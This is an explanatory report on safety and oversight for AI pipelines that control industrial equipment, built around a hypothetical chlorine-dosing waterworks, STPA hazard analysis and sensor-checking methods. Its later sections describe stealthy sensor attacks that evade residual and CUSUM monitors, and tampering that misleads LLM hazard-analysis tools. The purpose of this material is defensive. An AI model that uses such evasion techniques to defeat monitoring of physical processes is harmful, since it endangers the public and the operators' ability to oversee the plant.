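# AI connected to sensors, data stores and machinery: what can go wrong and where people can inspect or stop it

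## What changes when AI is connected to sensors, data and machinery

On its own, an AI model only turns inputs, such as a set of readings, into outputs, such as a number, a label, a passage of text or a proposed action. It starts to affect a chemical plant, a car, a patient or a company's files once other equipment supplies its inputs and carries out its outputs. The chain from sensors and stored data, through the model, to the devices or software that act is called a pipeline. AI pipelines already run parts of gas plants and data centres. AI agents that edit files or send messages work the same way, but act on other computer systems instead of valves and motors.

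Connecting an AI model to equipment makes its mistakes more harmful, because the equipment acts on them. It also makes possible accidents in which every part works correctly and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

### The four parts and the loop

Sensors measure things such as temperature, flow or the scene in front of a camera. Data stores are the databases, document collections, logs and memories that the model reads from or writes to. The model computes an output from the sensor readings and stored data. An output controller, which may be hardware or software, turns that output into an action on another computer system or on an actuator. An actuator is a device, such as a valve, motor or brake, that changes the physical world on command.

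In a hypothetical waterworks, a model sets the chlorine dose. A probe measures the chlorine in a tank, a meter measures the flow of water, and a database holds past readings and laboratory results. The model uses this data to compute a dose. That dose becomes the setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold by running a pump.

The pump changes the water, the probe measures the changed water, and the new reading goes back to the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a control loop as a repeating cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, where sensing includes measuring what the last intervention did. Its standard example is a thermostat. Even a loop this simple can fail at any step. Sensors can distort or lag, a decision rule can be too rigid for the situation, and a correct action can come at the wrong moment. A heating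 system that measured the room temperature once a year would fail however powerful its heater was. Chin and colleagues add that a good decision has to allow for its own later effects, because feedback can reinforce an unwanted outcome as easily as it can correct one.

An AI system that controls machinery has a harder problem than one that only makes predictions, such as rainfall forecasts, because its actions change the conditions it must respond to next. For example, each chlorine dose changes the chlorine level used to set the next dose. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) points out that traditional online learning, in which a model updates as data arrive, is not intended to handle problems where actions change the environment. The paper looks instead to reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the long-run reward from a sequence of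 actions.

### Advisory and closed-loop operation

In advisory operation, the model produces a recommendation, and a person or another system decides whether to act on it. In closed-loop operation, the output controller carries out the model's output without a person's approval, and the result becomes new input to the model.

If the waterworks model computes a chlorine dose several times too high in advisory operation, the figure appears on a screen, and an operator who knows the usual dose can reject it, call the laboratory and leave the pump alone. In closed-loop operation, the same error speeds up the pump at once, and chlorine builds up in the tank, possibly before the operator notices.

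What happens next depends on the source of the error. If the model miscalculated once and the probe works, the readings rise, the model lowers its next outputs, and the loop corrects the error. If the probe has fouled and reads low, the loop makes the error worse, because every reading shows too little chlorine and the model responds by adding more. An advisory model would repeat the same bad recommendation, but the operator would have a chance to question it each time. That protection lasts only as long as the operator keeps checking, and human attention is limited. If the operator approves every recommendation out of habit, the system works much as if the model controlled the dosing directly.

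Organisations let AI control machinery directly, often for good reasons. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind gave data-centre operators a system that recommended cooling settings. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned from the recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The next version controlled the cooling itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. A local control system checked the choice again before carrying it out. Over nine months the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent, even though the engineers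 had confined the system to a narrow operating range. Operators could take back control at any time.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa put several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). It trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and handed over control in three phases. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less power. Operators also intervened manually far less.

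Speed also limits whether a person can approve each action. A self-driving car would be useless if it waited for approval every time it needed to brake, so the choice between the two modes hardly arises there. The cooling and gas cases did allow a choice, but it involved a trade-off. Google's operators wanted to be rid of the manual work, but that work included reading each recommendation before it took effect.

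### Normal accidents and high reliability

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of why systems like these have accidents, which he set out in his book *Normal Accidents*. He attributed such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators cannot fully foresee. Tight coupling means that parts are connected with so little slack or delay that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that, once started, has to finish within a certain period. By that test, only hospitals among health-care organisations are tightly coupled, though many of the others are complex.

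When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, people understand it too poorly to diagnose a small failure and have too little time to contain it. At Three Mile Island, a minor local problem and operators' misunderstanding of what their actions were doing quickly grew into a crisis that nearly released radiation on a disastrous scale. Perrow concluded that such accidents are "normal" for some technologies, meaning that the design makes them inevitable. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy extended the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They judged AI systems already highly complex and expected coupling to grow as algorithms interact directly with one another.

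Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that well-run organisations can manage what Perrow thought unmanageable, since some run hazardous systems for decades with very few accidents. They studied US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found technical expertise, a preoccupation with failure, and a willingness to let the people closest to the work make decisions in a crisis. They also found deliberate duplication. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

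*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticized both normal accident theory and the theory of high reliability organizations. Perrow had placed aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category and manufacturing in a much safer one. Yet airliners rarely crashed and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, while refineries and chemical plants had high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents.

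The reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The organisations they studied also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, technology that changed slowly, and (for aircraft carriers in peacetime) few goals that competed with safety. Because the researchers picked organisations for their good records, they could not show that the organisations' habits produced those records.

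A pipeline built around a learned model will usually lack those advantages. Its operators seldom fully understand why the model gives a particular output, and the owner may replace the model within a year. Good control-room habits are still worth having, but the reliability research gives weak grounds for relying on them alone. The more useful lesson is that coupling is largely a design choice. Engineers can add slack, separate parts that do not need to interact, or remove a hazard altogether. However, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and efficiency is frequently why the organisation connected the parts.

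### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson and colleagues also objected to an assumption both camps shared, that accidents begin with something failing. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other. The Chernobyl accident happened even though nuclear plants of that design have a calculated average time between failures of 10,000 years.

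Their clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and, as expected, produced spurious signals. The onboard software treated the signals as proof of touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and software would interact. They conclude that safety "is a system property, not a component property".

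*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that responsible AI developers need benchmark results, tests of robustness to altered inputs and measures of bias, but that these describe a component and cannot establish that the deployed system is safe. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about, and fatal crashes followed.

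Stored data can produce the same effect without any machinery. Kroll and colleagues cite a US health-care model that directed extra care to high-risk patients and used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had spent far less than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs and could have misdirected care even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

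For a pipeline, the failures that come with connection are mainly these:

- The output controller executes the model's errors. A wrong number on a screen is a nuisance, and the same number sent to a pump changes the water.
- Faults spread from one part to the next, the more readily the tighter the coupling, which is why CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists cascading failure among the risks.
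- Outputs corrupt later inputs. The fouled chlorine probe does this within minutes. A slower version runs through the data store: if the waterworks logs every dose and engineers train the next model on the log, old errors become examples of normal practice.
- One fault defeats several checks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring seal behind the first, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues note that the spare also made managers overconfident about launching in the cold. If the waterworks' high-chlorine alarm reads the same probe as the model, a single fouled probe disables both.
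- No single party knows the whole. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, different people had made decisions about the vessel, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, each reasonable within its own limits and each made without sight of the others. AI pipelines invite the same division, with one firm supplying the probe, another the database and a third the model. Stoica and colleagues foresaw in 2017 that AI systems would come to depend on data owned by several organisations.

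### People in, on and out of the loop

Whether anyone catches such a failure depends partly on people's role in the process. The usual terms for these roles draw heavily on debates about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a human "in the loop" as directly involved in the process, a human "on the loop" as overseeing a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human "out of the loop" as absent from it. In 2012, Human Rights Watch gave a stricter definition for weapons, under which an in-the-loop robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

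When AI advises and a human decides, the person is "in the loop". In closed-loop operation, people are "on the loop" or "out of the loop". DiNapoli grants that these phrases are appealing but notes that they simplify. They leave out much of what someone judging a pipeline needs to know. An operator "on the loop" might have all the pump's readings or a way to stop it, but not both.

An inspection point is a place in the pipeline where a person or an independent check can examine what is passing through. An intervention point is a place where a person or an independent device can block, change or halt it. At the waterworks, a display of the chlorine concentration is an inspection point, and a hand valve on the dosing line is an intervention point. Someone at the valve who cannot see the display does not know when to use the valve. One place can be both, as when an operator reads a proposed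 dose and must confirm it before the pump changes speed.

Who should be allowed to use an intervention point depends on what happens when they use it. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the surrounding sky is mostly empty, so aborting a landing is almost always safe. At busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing to avoid one danger have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They could not see enough of the airport to know that aborting would create a new danger.

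### The waterworks tank

How much time an operator has to act depends on the physical process, which at the waterworks can be described by a single equation. After dosing, the water enters a contact tank, where the chlorine disinfects it. The tank is well mixed, so the chlorine concentration is the same throughout. Its residence time, the tank's volume divided by the flow through it, is 30 minutes. The normal concentration is 2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and the upper limit is 4 mg/L. The calculation ignores the decay of chlorine as it reacts with material in the water.

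In each minute, incoming water replaces about one-thirtieth of the tank's contents. If the incoming water carries a dose D and the tank holds a concentration C, then C changes at a rate of (D − C)/30 per minute. Solving for C gives

C(t) = D + (C0 − D)e^(−t/30)

where C0 is the concentration at the start, t is the time in minutes since the dose changed, and D, C0 and C(t) are all in mg/L. At t = 0 the formula returns C0. As t grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the concentration approaches D, quickly at first and then more slowly. After 30 minutes about 37 percent of the original gap between C0 and D remains.

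The formula holds while the dose stays constant. In closed-loop operation, the model may change the dose every few minutes, and each change restarts the calculation with C0 set to the tank's concentration at that moment. The tank also delays the effect of a wrong dose on the town's tap water, because the concentration of the water leaving the tank takes time to rise.

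## Mapping the pipeline and finding where it can cause harm

In the tank formula, the chlorine concentration depends on the dose D, so the first job at the waterworks is to find everything that can change D. The model can change it, as can an operator at the control-room screen, a technician with a laptop, the program inside the pump's controller, and the supplier who updates the model over the internet. An engineer who overlooks one of these leaves that route to the tank without safeguards.

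An inventory first records the pipeline's parts and the connections between them. A hazard analysis then identifies how the connected parts could cause harm.

### Taking the inventory

1. List every AI component and everything that depends on it. Some components are easy to miss, because vendors now build AI into operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Alarms, reports and other models may depend on a component's output. So may people: if operators stopped measuring chlorine by hand when the model arrived, they now depend on it.
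2. Trace each data path from its source to its last effect, and back to the model if it returns there. Include slow paths, such as a log that engineers use to train the next model, and paths outside the network, such as a USB drive that carries new software to a controller.
3. Mark every path that has write access, the technical ability to change data, settings or commands in another system. What matters is what the connection permits, whatever its intended use. A model that everyone regards as advisory has write access if its account can change the setpoint.
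4. Name an owner for each link, meaning a person who knows what passes along it, approves changes to it and can disconnect it.

Part of the inventory for the waterworks might look like this:

| Link | What passes along it | Write access | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe to model | Chlorine readings | None | Maintenance team |
| Laboratory to database | Test results | To the stored data | Laboratory manager |
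| Model to pump controller | Dose setpoint | To the dose | Control engineer |
| Dose log to model training | Past doses and readings | To the next model | Model supplier |
| Supplier's cloud to model | Software updates | To the model, and through it to the dose | Nobody at the waterworks |

The last row needs attention first because the supplier can change how the plant doses its water without touching the pump, and nobody on site would know when that happened. The waterworks could fix this by naming an engineer who must approve each update.

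An AI agent can also have write access through a person. Suppose an agent in the office writes maintenance orders and a technician carries them out without questioning them. The agent has no connection to any valve, but it can still get valves opened and closed. For agents that work only with software, the map consists mostly of accounts and permissions, showing which mailboxes, folders and programs the agent can read and which it can change.

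Suppliers hold much of this information. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partner agencies advise plant owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the operational technology (OT) supplier and any firm that integrates or manages the system. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs, and that let the operator switch AI features off. Before relying on the option to switch AI off, the owner should know what would replace it. In a SANS Institute survey reported in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), only 15 percent of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours.

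### How many organisations have a map

Few industrial organisations seem to have a map of their AI pipeline. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 37 percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). Among the AI deployments in operation, 26 percent had write access to the control systems, usually through the cloud. A further 26 percent of respondents did not know whether theirs had it.

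The uncertainty arises because such a system typically joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the three parties documents whether the combination can send commands to the plant. An attacker who took over that path could push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment limits before they reach the controller.

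These percentages are rough guides. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announced the results, acknowledges a sponsor and lists a product-marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as Hoffman's co-presenter. Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security's article gives the number of respondents. Some of those who were unsure may also have been security staff whose control-room colleagues knew the answer, although the people defending the plant would still have lacked the information.

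In a second survey, by Takepoint Research, only 11.9 percent of respondents had made and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly change a physical process, interfere with a safety system or interrupt operations. Nozomi Networks (2026) announced the result and sponsored the survey with BlastWave and Industrial Cyber. Nozomi and BlastWave sell security products for industrial networks, so they benefit when buyers worry about gaps. The survey also concerned AI for cybersecurity, which respondents used mostly to detect threats and monitor networks, so many of the other 88 percent may have had little AI that could control physical equipment. The figure does not show that they were running unmapped AI controllers.

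Older equipment makes the inventory harder. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) describes a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders. Most large operators could not see every device on their OT networks, and 52 percent named old equipment as a visibility problem. In 74 percent of cases the organisation had not integrated security for its office computers with that for its industrial ones. A path from a cloud model to a pump crosses both systems, so each security team may see only the part in its own system.

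### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The uses of AI in this table come from the guidance by CISA and its partners, and the last column places the waterworks' equipment at its level.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | At the waterworks |
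|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models | Probe, flow meter, pump |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Compact models that detect anomalies or balance loads | Pump controller |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble | Chlorine display and alarms |
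| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators | Database, dosing model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data | Billing, purchasing, reports |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text, at levels 4 and 5. In most of these examples, the model detects, predicts or advises, and a person acts.

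People can underestimate the risk from a model if they look only at the level where it runs. The dosing model runs at level 3 but writes to a controller at level 1, and a model in a supplier's cloud can do the same from outside the site. An inventory should therefore record both the level where each AI component runs and the lowest level it can change.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, with no persistent connection back into the plant. This works well when the AI only advises, since a person can read the recommendation on one system and act on another. Closed-loop operation from the cloud needs some return path. The plant can fetch each setpoint itself, which avoids leaving a connection open but doesn't stop a wrong setpoint from getting through. Running the model on site means the plant no longer depends on the cloud, but the owner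 then has to maintain the model.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance is the closest thing to an official international position on AI in industrial control. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents in critical infrastructure, and owners may also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety, and does not cover bias, ethics or the misuse of AI.

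Its advice falls under four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Owners should learn how AI fails and check that its makers built it securely. Staff should keep their manual skills and practise checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Before buying an AI system, the owner should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The owner also needs to know where plant data goes, since readings used in training may persist in a model long after they would otherwise have disappeared.
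- **Establish governance and assurance frameworks.** Each party needs defined responsibilities. Testing should begin away from the live plant, and the owner should set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems.
- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** This is where the agencies ask for an inventory of AI components and whatever relies on them. They also want logs that identify the AI separately from any human or ordinary machine user, and emergency plans that cover the AI's own ways of failing.

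The agencies list ten kinds of risk. Several concern the model and its data: attacks, poor-quality data, drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), opaque decisions and unreliable outputs. Others concern the plant around it, such as false alarms that distract operators, lost skills, equipment that does not work together, added complexity and trouble proving compliance with regulations. In discussing unreliability, the agencies apply Perrow's argument to a practical setting, warning that AI can couple actions more tightly and raise the risk of cascading failure. If the dosing model and a second model that controls flow each respond to the other's changes within seconds, an error in one reaches the other before an operator has read the first alarm.

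The agencies are firmest about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. Better models would weaken that reason, but would not by themselves resolve the agencies' other concerns, that operators often cannot audit how a model reached a decision and that an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. The agencies are less strict about AI in general. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, which does not rule out closed-loop systems like those at Google and Fadhili.

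The guidance is voluntary. Companies that sell industrial security products, including Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. It covers what owners should consider, but its main practical limit is that it gives them no method for working out how their own plant could cause harm.

### Finding the hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such method. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on safety as a property of the whole system, described in the previous section. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, divides STPA into five steps.

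**Losses and hazards.** The analyst starts with the outcomes nobody will accept. At the waterworks these are that people fall ill from the water (L1) and that the town has no water (L2). A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that this differs from the older idea of a hazard as a source of harm, typically a failing component. The two hazards used here both lead to L1:

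- H1: water leaves the tank with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine.
- H2: water leaves the tank with too little chlorine to disinfect it.

Turning each hazard round gives a safety constraint. For H1, the concentration of the water leaving the tank must never exceed 4 mg/L.

**Control structure.** Next the analyst draws every controller, with arrows for the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The model sends commands to the pump controller, which runs the pump, and the probe sends its readings to the model. The operator can switch the model off or set the dose by hand, and sees the readings on a screen. The supplier changes the model, and managers decide how many operators are on shift. Most of these arrows come from the inventory, but drawing them shows where others are missing. The supplier sees the tank's readings only afterwards,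 in the dose log, and the maintenance crew removes the probe for cleaning without any signal reaching the model.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways the controller could create a hazard: failing to give the command when it is needed, giving it when it is unsafe, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. The table applies these to the model and the operator.

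| Kind | Unsafe action at the waterworks | Hazard | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model does not raise the dose when dirtier river water uses up more chlorine | H2 | The dose must rise before the concentration falls below the disinfection minimum |
| Not given | The operator leaves the model running after the probe has fouled | H1 | The operator must be able to see that the reading is wrong |
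| Given, causing a hazard | The model raises the dose when the tank already holds enough chlorine | H1 | The model must not raise the dose on a reading that does not come from the tank |
| Wrong time or order | The operator restarts the model before the crew has put the probe back | H1 | The crew must confirm that the probe is in place before a restart |
| Too long | The model holds a temporary dose of 6 mg/L for more than about 21 minutes | H1 | Every temporary dose must have a time limit |
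| Too short | The model ends a temporary increase while dirty water is still arriving | H2 | The increase must last until the incoming water is clean |

The 21 minutes come from the tank formula. If the tank starts at the normal 2 mg/L, a dose of 6 mg/L gives C(t) = 6 − 4e^(−t/30), which reaches 4 mg/L at t = 30 ln 2, or about 20.8 minutes. That dose is safe for 15 minutes but not for 30, so a check on the size of the dose alone would not catch the error.

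**Causal scenarios.** The analyst then asks how each unsafe action could happen. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) look for causes in each part of the loop. A control rule may be wrong from the start or become wrong as the process changes. The controller's model of the process may be wrong, and sensors and actuators can fail or lag. A safe command can also fail to take effect, as when a network fault leaves an old setpoint in the pump controller.

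The model might raise the dose when the tank already holds enough chlorine because the probe is fouled, or because the crew has lifted the probe out to clean it and stood it in a bucket of unchlorinated water. In the second case, the probe correctly measures almost no chlorine, and the model responds as designed by setting its maximum dose, say 10 mg/L, which the pump delivers. The tank passes the 4 mg/L limit after 8.6 minutes and reaches about 5.1 mg/L if the cleaning takes 15 minutes. Even if the model then stops dosing altogether, the tank needs nearly 8 more minutes to fall back to the limit.

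The last step turns the scenarios into safety requirements, which are rules for the system's design and for the people who run the system. In this example, the crew must put the dosing on hold before lifting the probe, and the pump controller should refuse a higher dose while the probe is out, neither of which requires a more accurate model.

### Comparison with failure analysis, and the record so far

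The usual component-by-component method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences. At the waterworks, the list would include "probe reads low", and the obvious remedy would be to clean the probe more often. But the accident just described can happen whenever the probe is cleaned, so more cleaning could make it more frequent. A careful team might still notice the bucket, but FMEA focuses on broken parts, and no part is broken in this accident.

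FMEA remains useful for what STPA does not cover. STPA works from the worst case and gives no failure rates, so the waterworks cannot use it to decide how many spare pumps to buy. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on an AI system that warns operators where leaking gas will spread, treats STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis, which seems the right way to use it.

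The best-known result from a software company predates the recent work on AI. Two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of one of the company's services. Mylius reports that they found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have spared Google at least four major incidents. This is a good result for a small effort, but that judgement was made after the incidents were known.

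Applications to AI have mostly been demonstrations. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion among experts may miss. Barrett and colleagues expected errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to manage, because an AI system and the person supervising it can work at very different speeds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derived the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint applies directly to pipelines. If the waterworks' supplier sends an update that lets the model control flow as well as chlorine, last year's analysis no longer covers the plant.

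None of this shows that STPA finds more hazards in AI systems than another method would in the same time. Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with alternatives, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. *RL-STPA* notes that STPA's steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. An engineer can read a conventional controller's program to see when it will raise the dose, but may discover how a network responds to unusual readings only by testing it.

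The results also depend on the analyst, who chooses which losses to consider, draws the boundary and decides which arrows belong in the diagram. An analyst who stops at the plant fence will leave out the supplier's cloud and every hazard that begins there. Mylius suggests that LLMs could take over more of the work, which would make it cheaper but add another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to LLM-based hazard-analysis tools. The hazards it identified included unlogged model calls, reports sent out with known errors unresolved, and a tampered description of the plant that steered the whole analysis. An LLM working from accurate drawings could still miss the bucket, because no drawing shows it. The crew who clean the probe are the people most likely to mention it, so they should be there when the analyst draws the diagram.

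## Checking what the sensors report

The waterworks' model overdosed the tank with chlorine because the probe was standing in a bucket and the model received only the probe's reading. A reading near zero can come from an unchlorinated tank, a dead probe or a probe in a bucket, and the number alone is not enough to distinguish them. A pipeline therefore needs to test its readings before acting on them, and it needs more than one test because readings can be misleading in different ways.

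### Four problems

**Failure.** A failed sensor may send nothing, stick at one value or jump to an absurd one. If a circuit breaks, the electronics can detect the fault and mark the reading as invalid. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, calls this "detected failed" data in its review of the Boeing 737 MAX. Damage that leaves the circuit intact is harder to detect. For example, a bird strike can bend a sensor so that the computer receives a wrong number marked as valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

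A sensor's calibration can **drift** slowly, and closed-loop operation hides the change. Suppose dirt on the probe makes it register only 80 percent of the chlorine present. The model raises the dose until the display shows the usual 2 mg/L, but the tank then holds 2.5 mg/L. If the probe registered only 50 percent, the tank would reach its 4 mg/L limit while the display still showed 2. The only sign of trouble is that the pump uses more chlorine than it used to.

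An attacker can feed a sensor a false signal or replace its readings before they reach the model. A competent attacker makes the false values look ordinary.

After a flood, the river may carry more organic matter than it ever did in the model's training data. Every sensor reading is correct, but the training data has no examples of what dose such water needs.

| Problem | How the reading looks | What can reveal it |
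|---|---|---|
| Failure | Missing, frozen or suddenly extreme | Range and rate limits, a second sensor |
| Drift | Normal, often exactly on target | A different kind of sensor, a prediction from the dose |
| Deception | Usually normal | A source the attacker does not control |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Correct | Comparison with the training data |

### Range and rate limits

The easiest check is to reject impossible values. The waterworks' maximum dose is 10 mg/L, so the concentration in the tank cannot be higher than that, and a reading of 14 mg/L must be wrong.

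A rate limit rejects readings that change faster than the chlorine concentration can. According to the tank formula, the concentration changes by (D − C)/30 per minute. From 2 mg/L, it can fall by about 0.07 mg/L in a minute with the pump off, or rise by about 0.27 mg/L at the maximum dose. A limit of 0.3 mg/L per minute allows both changes and leaves some room for chlorine that dirty water uses up. When the crew moves the probe to the bucket, the reading drops by almost 2 mg/L within seconds, so this one-line check would have caught the accident.

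It would do so only if the alarm stays on until a person clears it. Once the probe is in the bucket, its readings are steady again, so a check that compares each reading only with the previous one would reject the first low value and accept the next. A rate limit also misses slow drift and constant errors present from the start.

### Comparing sensors, and what voting is worth

A second probe in the same tank can expose a constant error, but if the two readings differ, they don't show which probe is wrong. With three probes, the pipeline can use the value that at least two of them give.

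Let p be the chance that any one probe is wrong when the model reads it, and assume the three probes fail independently. The vote fails if at least two are wrong. The chance of exactly two is 3p²(1 − p) and the chance of all three is p³, which add up to 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1 percent, the vote fails about 0.03 percent of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as a single probe.

Probes in the same tank rarely fail independently, though. The same slime grows on all three, and a technician may calibrate them all with the same bad bottle of test solution. Suppose each probe fails 1 percent of the time, and 5 percent of those failures come from a cause that strikes all three together. That shared cause defeats the vote 0.05 percent of the time. By the voting formula, the remaining failures, at 0.95 percent per probe, defeat it about another 0.027 percent of the time. The total is about 0.08 percent,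 roughly two-thirds of it from the shared cause.

Adding a fourth and fifth identical probe would shrink only the smaller part. The waterworks would gain more from a probe that works on a different principle, or from a daily hand test by someone who uses separate supplies. The 5 percent is an assumption made for the calculation, and the share could easily be higher for three identical probes mounted side by side.

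### Comparing readings with a physical model

The waterworks can also predict the correct probe reading from the tank formula and the doses the pump has delivered. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. In the drift example, the pump delivers 2.5 mg/L, the formula predicts 2.5 mg/L and the fouled probe shows 2 mg/L, so the residual is −0.5 mg/L.

The prediction has to run independently of the probe. If the software restarts it from the latest reading every minute, it starts at the false 2 mg/L and predicts about 2.017 mg/L a minute later. The residual is then only −0.017 mg/L, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement noise.

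A simple test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large, say beyond 0.3 mg/L in either direction. It would miss a steady error of 0.2. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b)

Here r_k is the residual at reading k, b is an allowance for ordinary error, and the sum S starts at zero. An alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold τ. With b at 0.1, τ at 1 and one reading a minute, a steady residual of 0.2 adds 0.1 to S each minute and sets off the alarm after ten minutes. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) explains that CUSUM is more sensitive than single-reading tests to small, persistent errors because its sum carries over from one reading to the next. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing τ to achieve a desired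 false-alarm rate.

Several kinds of error still get through:

- Errors within the allowance. A steady residual of 0.1 or less never accumulates. At the waterworks this is harmless, and an engineer can work backwards, choosing b so that the largest hidden error is one the process can tolerate.
- Errors that the prediction shares. If engineers tuned the prediction on months of data from a fouled probe, it will reproduce the fouling.
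- False readings that obey the physics. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, simulated attacks on two standard models of water networks. By keeping the false values consistent with the hydraulics, they raised operating costs and altered flows for extended periods without triggering the monitoring. Their simulated attacker needed to know only the targeted sensors and the pipes connected to them.
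- Attacks that hide among false alarms. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker who causes alarms no more often than the usual false-alarm rate can push a system arbitrarily far off course unless it has further checks.

One such further check tests whether the residuals fall randomly on both sides of zero, as noise does. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) shows that this test prevents an attacker from steadily pushing the error to one side, which limits the damage but doesn't rule it out.

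A large residual can also have several causes. The probe may be wrong, the pump may be delivering less than the log shows, or dirty water may be using up chlorine in a way the formula does not account for.

### When normal operation changes

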